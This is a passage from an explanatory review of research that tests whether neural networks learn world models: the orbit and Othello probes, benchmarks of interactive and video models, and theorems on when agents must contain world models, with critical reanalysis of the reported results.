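where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. The training data were the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the correct force for 1% of the points. The predicted forces for the other points were poor. As a control, the researchers gave the same kind of data to an oracle that finds the two labelled points whose true states are closest to the new one. Its predictions were good, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that had the state.

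The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to find out what law the network's predictions followed. They first fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They then drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions and searched for a formula to fit each sample.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
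|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. When the researchers applied the procedure to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

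Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so the same function produced them all. The formulas are good evidence that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but not that the network switches between laws.

The size of the force is also harder for the network to predict than for the oracle, because the oracle is given the planet's mass. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network can't infer it from the positions. It could work out the missing factor only from the two labelled points per test system in the training data. This problem affects two other results less. For the force vectors, the researchers scaled each orbit's largest force to 1, so the masses didn't matter. And when the two bodies had similar masses, which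 can be inferred from their movements, symbolic regression still found the wrong law, m₁/e^r.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, without telling them what the values represented. Most of their predictions were poor, but the models date from 2025 and the test covered only five solar systems.

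### Lattices and Othello

The discrete version of the test used two worlds, a lattice and Othello. The lattice is a line of two to five positions on which an agent starts at the left end and can move left, move right or stay put. Vafa and colleagues pretrained five kinds of network on each world: a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM), and two newer designs that also carry a running summary of the sequence (Mamba and Mamba-2).

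On the next-token test, all five networks scored 1.00 for the lattice with five positions and between 0.992 and 0.999 for Othello. The main text also gives about 90% for Othello, but the table in the appendix contradicts this.

The next table compares untrained networks (before the arrow) with pretrained ones (after it). Most standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03.

| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
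|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the lattice, pretraining mostly helped, although scores were lower for longer lines. In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for every network. For the RNN this was probably still an improvement, because the untrained RNN's scores are close to those of random guessing. That explanation does not apply to the transformer. Pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624, so by this test, pretraining on 20 million legal games gave it no bias towards the board.

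The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, and the pretrained transformer never scored well on both R-IB and D-IB. Its R-IB fell from 0.862 with 10 examples to 0.578 with 500, while its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The networks don't extrapolate from the board. Vafa and colleagues suspected that they instead group boards by their legal next moves, since pretraining rewards nothing else. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. All five networks showed the same pattern, in Othello and on the lattice.

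The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained Mamba networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but similarity between states might explain part of them. On the lattice, the positions that share the same legal moves are next to each other in the middle of the line. Pairs of Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than other pairs. A board with one or two wrong discs will also sometimes allow the right moves by chance. Comparing equally similar boards, or adding random errors to true boards, would help separate these explanations.

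The finding is compatible with researchers' successful edits to the encoded board, because they made those edits in the middle layers. If the last layer holds mainly the legal moves, a network learning a new task from 100 examples might rely mostly on those moves.

### Do better scores predict better transfer?

Vafa and colleagues next trained the Othello networks on three ordinary functions of the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Pretraining improved accuracy for all five networks on all three tasks. For the transformer, it raised accuracy on the first task from 75.4% to 95.6%, even though its scores on the inductive bias probe had not improved.

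The paper reports that networks with better probe scores transfer better, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between task performance and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but it prints these correlations without signs. Recalculating the three correlations for accuracy from the paper's tables, using all ten trained and untrained networks, gives values that closely match the published ones in size but are all negative. Networks with a higher ratio were therefore less accurate on the new tasks. The untrained RNN has a large influence because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5, but the correlations are still negative without it. (A caption gives the ratio as R-IB / D-IB, but that formula doesn't reproduce the published values.) The tables therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts transfer.

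### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the network was designed and trained.

They first examined the bins. Each bin has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original orbit network, a linear probe on the embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The probe's reconstruction of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

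To study how such a map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. For D training tokens and V bins, the part of the coordinate that the probe could not explain was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained part by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Fewer bins therefore gave a better map, but bins that are too wide make predictions imprecise.

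They then removed the bins and trained the network directly on the coordinates of simulated orbits around a fixed star. Small errors accumulated, and some predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this, because the network learned to correct errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could be better when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found bins worked better.

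But these changes alone did not make the network represent forces accurately. How accurately it did so also depended on how many past positions it could see. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes.

| Visible positions | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, so training for accuracy does little to favor networks that use forces.

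The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. If the time step Δt is short, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t),

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the acceleration is nearly all that the network has left to compute. A force that follows almost directly from the input and the correct output is close to the trivial cases that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude with their "emergent" condition. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes instead of fine-tuning, so they did not test whether the Newtonian network would use forces in a new task.

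In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers of nearly the same size as the original, also with 7,000 bins, and then fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force direction by its cosine with the true one, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network averaged 0.337 over 16 orbits. A network that predicted positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own activations would change over time, averaged 0.544 and did better on 13 of the 16 orbits. These design changes seem to help, but a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57°, and the comparison used only one training run of each network.

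### Does fine-tuning overwrite what the network knew?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network had learned about forces and that fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge. They repeated the experiment and tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
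| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and the altered neurons there encoded the planet's speed and distance less well than before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, unlike in pretraining. This resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image classifiers.

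The comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose the layer for the linear probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, and they seem to have trained the probes on the more varied pretraining data. They also report no result for an untrained network. But the gap is large, and fine-tuning can also make a pretrained network appear to have learned more than it did. In a simulation of supernovae, pretrained networks predicted poorly, and linear probes on them reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true energy. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new labels.

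Fine-tuning harms some networks more than others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) tested models of brain recordings and found that full fine-tuning did worse than a probe on the frozen network in 28 of 109 conditions. One model lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while another gained in 19 of 25.

For Othello, gradual overwriting is a less likely explanation. Between 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer's R-IB rose from 0.712 to 0.714 and its D-IB rose from 0.619 to 0.629. If further training had been erasing the model's representation of the board, at least one score should have fallen.

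Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they test a learning algorithm, which includes the fine-tuning. If the network encodes information about forces but loses it as soon as it learns a new task, that information is of little use to someone who plans to fine-tune the network. The objection still means that a low score doesn't show that pretraining taught the network nothing about the state.

### Odd tasks and other descriptions of the state

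Tasks with random labels are unusual because two Othello boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, whereas most useful properties of a board, such as the number of black discs, change little between them. A network that treated similar boards alike would therefore lose points on D-IB, even if it encoded every disc correctly. This penalty matters particularly here because all the test positions came from openings that lead to a single board after ten moves. It may also help explain why pretraining improved the three ordinary tasks but not the transformer's probe scores.

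R-IB is less vulnerable to this objection because a network whose predictions depended only on the board would score 1, no matter how odd the labels were. If the scale is linear, the pretrained transformer's score of 0.703 means it made the same prediction for the same board about 85% of the time, so the order of the moves still affected its answers.

A network might also use a different but equally valid description of the state. R-IB and D-IB allow for this because they depend only on whether two inputs share a state, but the general version does not. For example, given the star's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa. But a linear function of position and velocity can be a complicated function of the ellipse. Different functions would therefore be simple for a network that describes orbits by their ellipses, and it would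 extrapolate differently from an oracle that uses position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues tried both a linear oracle and a small neural network as the oracle, but both started from position and velocity.

This objection does not explain the poor force vectors. The force always points towards the star, and its relative size along an orbit depends only on the distance to it, so the network could have computed both from the positions in its input. Inaccurate embeddings of those positions, or damage from fine-tuning, are more likely explanations.

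## Testing world models in interactive environments and video

In Othello, chess and the taxi rides, a network's input is enough to determine the exact state of the world. An agent that explores a building or a network that processes video usually receives incomplete information, because a wall, for example, may hide an object. The same action may also have different results. Researchers describe such settings as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP has the states, actions and transition function of the reinforcement-learning definition, plus a set of observations O and a function Ω that gives the probability of each observation for each state and action.

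Errors are harder to define in interactive environments and video than in a fully known finite world, where researchers can count illegal moves. When the next event is uncertain, a single outcome doesn't show whether a prediction was good. A generated video can also look convincing even when objects in it move in physically impossible ways.

### Exploring first and answering questions later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol called WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. It uses questions whose answers depend on how the whole environment works, such as whether one state can be reached from another.

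The agent first explores an environment M for as long as it likes. It receives no reward, and it can reset the environment to its starting state at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. When it asks to be tested, the protocol draws those details, ξ, at random and constructs the test:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H).

M′ is a modified version of the environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. The score depends only on what the agent does in M′, so people and networks can take the same test. The agent cannot prepare by memorising how to earn a reward, because the exploration phase has none.

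The benchmark built on this protocol, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Some resemble board games or arcade games, and others imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles. In one, the agent moves a probe around the grid to find hidden treasure, while a blue bar gives a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest one. The agent can press four arrow keys, click on a cell or do nothing. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

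- In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a sequence whose later frames are partly hidden. It then chooses the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one rule of the world changes during the test, and the agent has to name the first step at which the change shows.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without using resets.

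Masked-frame prediction and planning are scored 0 or 1. In change detection, the right step or the one just before it gets full credit, any step before those gets none, and a later step gets partial credit.

### Scores on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The table gives the scores as percentages.

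| Agent | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile) | 90.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

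Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human figure, rather than the average, because they suspected that many low scores came from lack of effort. On an all-or-nothing task, this gives people full marks if about five of the 20 succeeded. Each model had one attempt, so the gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks.

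The models from 2025 did little better than an agent acting at random. Warrier and colleagues' random agent reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any of those five models. Random guessing scores 16.7% on masked frames. In change detection, the published formula never gives a late answer less than about 0.2, and random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases, so an agent that pressed random keys for 1,000 steps and then named the last frame would score at least 16%. These three figures average about 24%, which is higher than the overall scores of three of the models and only slightly below those of Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. The comparison is rough because the models probably took far fewer steps, but only Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead, and none of its lead comes from change detection.

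Opus 4.6 was also the first model to score above zero in two of the worlds. In 12 other worlds, every model scored zero on all three tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### Knowing the rules is not enough

Warrier and colleagues also built an agent with direct access to the program that runs each world, which gave it a perfect world model. It still scored below people on all three types of task. It searched at most ten moves ahead when planning, and in change detection it acted at random instead of choosing actions likely to reveal a difference. A low score on AutumnBench can therefore result from poor planning or poor experiments, even if the agent's world model is perfect.

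The language models explored noticeably worse than people did. Resetting and doing nothing made up about a quarter of people's distinct actions, but less than 7% of any model's. People also tended to replay nearly the same moves after a reset, as they would if they wanted to vary one thing at a time. The overlap between the moves before and after a reset, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

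According to its notes from one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right arrow, saw a blue cell move left, and concluded after a few more tries that the arrow keys worked in reverse. During the test, the cell moved even when nobody pressed a key. The model could have discovered this during exploration by waiting without pressing anything, but its notes don't record it trying that.

While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of the rules in a world's program, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Four of the five models from 2025 tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules (correlations of 0.31 to 0.40). Poor exploration may lower scores, but the same pattern could appear if some worlds were easier both to explore and to score well in.

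### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't say what they expect to happen, so psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long they look at each. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one scene, but never reappear in the other. If an infant looks longer at the impossible scene, this suggests that it violated the infant's expectations.

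In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used this method on V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts hidden. Its encoder turns the visible parts into activations, and its predictor uses these to predict the activations for the hidden parts, rather than their individual pixels.

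After training, Garrido and colleagues measured the network's surprise at each time t as its prediction error:

S(t) = ‖p(f(past)) − g(future)‖₁.

Here f encodes a few frames starting at t, p predicts the activations for the next frames, and g computes the actual activations for those frames. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers averaged S over each video in a matched pair and classified the one with the higher average as impossible. They did not train the network on this task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

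V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which also uses simulated scenes but tests more properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Untrained networks mostly scored near 50%. They reached about 58% on GRASP's test of whether unsupported objects fall, probably because the paired videos also differ in ways unrelated to physics.

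The results varied by property. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape. On GRASP, it did not do significantly better than they did at detecting that objects had passed through each other, failed to react to a collision or changed colour. InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity did not fairly test the network, because they depend on an earlier clip that was too far back for its memory.

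Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames separately for each property to get the best result, which somewhat inflates the scores. But they did the same for the other models, and V-JEPA still did better than chance with one fixed setting. It scored over 70% on every IntPhys property after training on only 128 hours of distinct video. They conclude that a network can learn basic expectations about objects without its designers building any in.

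Garrido and colleagues also argue that the main reason for V-JEPA's success is that it predicts activations instead of pixels. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video. But the language models took a different test, because the researchers could only ask them which video was impossible. Later results also weaken the argument. Cosmos, a network built to generate video, scored 85.4% on IntPhys, close to the 87.2% of V-JEPA's successor. But Cosmos predicts in a compressed space, so predicting raw pixels may still be a handicap.

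### Why a harder test gave a different answer

Those later scores come from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long. The scenes look realistic, with shadows and complex backgrounds, and in every video an object disappears from view, often because the camera turns away.

The videos come in groups of four. In two videos from one group, a silver ball rolls towards a brick. It bounces off in one, which is possible, and passes straight through in the other, which is not. The other two videos have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and the sudden turn is not. A network that simply treated sudden turns as unlikely would get one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%.

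The table shows percentage accuracy on the two tests. The held-out videos are a separate set whose answers Bordes and colleagues have not published.

| Viewer | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
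| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The people first saw ten ordinary videos, then rated each test video for plausibility, and the majority vote of three raters decided each answer. The models' scores on the main set are their best from about a dozen settings, so even the small leads over chance partly reflect selection.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics, whereas Bordes and colleagues conclude that current models have not learned a good physical world model. The two papers share several authors and use much the same method, so the difference must come mainly from the videos. One likely cause is memory, because V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time and objects in IntPhys 2 often stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. If an object disappears before the network's window begins, the network has no input from which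 to predict that it will reappear.

The surprise signal is also weak. When an object vanished in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise rose by about 0.008 from 0.56, or 1.4%. In a realistic scene, small differences in lighting or video compression might easily hide a change of that size. Moving cameras don't seem to be the main problem, because the networks were also close to chance with fixed cameras.

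V-JEPA can therefore detect certain violations in short, simple scenes, where it scored 98% on IntPhys. This ability does not extend to the longer and more complex scenes of IntPhys 2, where it scored 54%. That score does not distinguish between a network that lacks the right expectations and one that has them but forgets what it saw. The language models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

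### Generated video

Video generators produce the next few seconds of a scene, so researchers can compare their output with what actually happens. Some researchers expect these networks to learn physics because predicting the next frame well requires a model of how things move. Sceptics reply that a network trained only on video gets no data about the effects of its own actions and can succeed by copying common patterns.

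Researchers can detect copying by testing a network on motion outside its training range. A network that had learned the rule for a freely rolling ball should apply it correctly to a ball moving faster than any in its training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that video models fitted motion within the training range but failed outside it.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, instead filmed unusual real events for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. The researchers filmed 66 such scenarios from three angles, twice each, which gave 396 eight-second videos. The model being tested receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three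 seconds, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

Four measures compare the result with the real video. Three are based on where pixels change, which is a rough guide to where things move. For example, spatial overlap is

|real motion ∩ generated motion| / |real motion ∪ generated motion|,

the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where at least one does. The second measure also requires the motion to happen at the right time, and the third takes account of how much motion there is at each place. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. Motamed and colleagues combine the four into one score and set 100% at the agreement between two real recordings of the same event.

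The best of eight model versions scored 29.5%. The eight included Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Pika 1.0, all of which are now old, so we can't infer much about current generators from the score. Motamed and colleagues also found that physical accuracy was unrelated to how realistic the videos looked, so a realistic look is poor evidence of accurate physics. With only eight versions, though, they could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

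A generator can also score poorly on Physics-IQ for reasons that have little to do with physics. If a generated ball follows a path of the right shape but half a ball's width too high, the spatial overlap score is only about a third. Many of the generators also received only a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving or, in some scenes, in which direction. In those cases, even a perfect understanding of physics wouldn't be enough to predict what happens next.

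*WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generated video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, for example that objects don't float or pass through each other. Because the video isn't compared with a particular recording, more than one outcome can count as correct, but a video of a ball that never moves could also get all five points.

The text prompt can also reveal the outcome. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt included the fall. Physics-IQ's prompts describe the start of the scene but not the outcome. A stronger control keeps the prompt the same and changes the scene, for example by removing the duck.

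According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, current video generators have learned regularities that usually agree with physics, such as that objects fall, but nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws. Strict obedience to those laws is a demanding standard, since people's expectations about moving objects are not exact either. It is more useful to measure how much the errors grow when a scene differs from the training videos.

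### Comparing the three designs

The three designs measure different abilities, and each has its own ways to go wrong.

| Design | What it measures | How a network without a good model could pass | How a network with a good model could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Telling possible events from impossible ones | The impossible video differs in some other way | The important event is too far back to remember |
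| Generation | Producing the right outcome | The scene is familiar, or the prompt gives the outcome | The starting frame omits a necessary fact, such as speed |
| Interaction | Using what was learned to reach a goal | Random actions are enough | The agent explores or plans badly |

A good result on one type of test does not predict good results on the others. The version of V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues studied could not take the other two tests, because it does not generate images or take actions into account. It might predict that a ball will reappear from behind a screen, but it cannot predict what would happen if someone moved the screen.

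Interactive tests come closest to testing for a world model in the stronger sense, one that predicts the effects of actions. Some researchers have tried to prove that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents must have such a model. But a failure on an interactive test is hard to interpret, because the agent may have chosen uninformative experiments, failed to learn the rules, or planned badly with them. Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving every agent the same record of someone else's exploration. If a language model did much better with a person's record than with its own, its main weakness would be choosing experiments. If it did no better, the problem would more likely be learning the rules or planning with them, and researchers could help separate those two by giving it the rules.

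## What theorems say about when a network must have a world model

The tests described so far examine particular networks, but several researchers have tried to prove that any system that performs well enough must have learned how its world works. If such a proof applied to a network, the network's performance alone would be evidence of a world model. But each proof depends on assumptions about the world and about what counts as good performance, and most concern agents that act, unlike the Othello network, which only predicts.

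### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a regulator that responds to a changing system. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and the two together determine the outcome Z. Regulation is optimal if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

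which means that it varies as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one response in each state.

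Conant and Ashby call h a model of the system, but this is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h could be a constant function that assigns the same action to every state. Most neural networks also give a single output for each input even before training, so we can't use the conclusion to tell what a network has learned.

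The premises rarely fit neural networks either. Training seldom aims for low-entropy outcomes, and it almost never produces the simplest optimal solution. An outcome can also have low entropy without being the desired one. The discussion of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* includes the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would count as a good regulator.

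In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove the broader result that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its input. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the model it attributes to the agent may be trivial.

### Agents that adapt to changes in the world

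More recent theorems use a stronger sense of "world model" and require much more of the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the world as a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility, the score it tries to maximise. They assume that the agent's regret, the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays small across a large set of changes to how the variables behave. They prove that the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of the world, or an exact one if the agent is optimal.

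An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent gains a point if it carries an umbrella when it rains, or leaves the umbrella at home when it doesn't. The normal probability of rain, p, is below 1/2, but the researcher doesn't know its value. The researcher imagines forcing it to rain with probability q and otherwise leaving the weather alone, which makes the total probability of rain q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella when this total passes 1/2, so if it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2.

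*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains how the argument extends to a network of causes. To keep its utility high despite the changes, the agent must take account of the direct causes of utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on. The argument does not cover variables that do not influence utility.

The extraction procedure also needs unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists extraction from a finite number of sampled actions as an open problem.

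Few real networks come close to meeting the premise. The taxi model trained on shortest paths, for example, failed after most detours. The theorem is more useful for predicting failure, because it implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some of the changes.

### Agents that reach many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the world fixed and vary the goals instead. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition function, written P(s′ | s, a) for action a leading from state s to state s′. They assume that:

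- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the exact state, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent follows a fixed rule, without randomness, that gives an action for each history and goal.
- For every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

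A goal's depth is the number of steps it prescribes, so "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of two. Goals can also offer alternatives, and the proof depends on these.

Suppose a researcher wants to know p = P(s′ | s, a). The researcher gives the agent a goal that requires it to try action a in state s ten times. The agent can meet this goal either by starting with action a and then reaching s′ in at most k of the tries, or by starting with another action b and then reaching s′ in more than k. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

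The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. If p = 0.3, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than k" for k = 2 and "at most k" for k = 3. The researcher raises k from 0, sees the agent switch at 3, and estimates p as 3/10.

A less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example the switch can come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

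The general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P̂ is the estimate and N tries correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1. The table gives this bound for P = 0.3.

| Tries | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Greater depth can make up for a lack of competence. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 100 tries reveals as much as a perfect agent does on goals with ten. The bound is weak for rare transitions, though. If P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent and 100 tries is about 0.003, three times the probability, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned much about such transitions.

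In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 to 0.031 at a depth of 200, and then stopped falling. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because using deeper goals cannot recover information the agents never learned.

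The method still worked even though all the agents violated the theorem's assumption by doing as badly as possible on some goals. However, each agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model from behaviour, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire one.

### Why short-term goals are not enough

The result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. To reach a door in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not the exact probability. It would choose the same action whether two actions had success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49.

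Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind don't narrow the possible range of any single transition probability. Their proof uses worlds where every action has the same effects. Every choice is optimal in such a world, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

Next-token predictors, like short-term agents, handle only one step at a time, but they output probabilities instead of a single choice, and exact next-token probabilities determine the probabilities of all longer continuations. The theorems about short-term and long-term agents therefore don't establish whether next-token predictors need a world model.

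### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions at random. The extension requires δ < 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

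Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent sees the exact state. The result holds even if every state looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually try action a in state s often enough. It needs to know p to choose its first action, but it doesn't need to know where it is or whether it has reached the goal.

This version of the theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to track the state of the world. The theorem also depends on the goals being defined in terms of the world's true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

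### Does the model have to be inside the agent?

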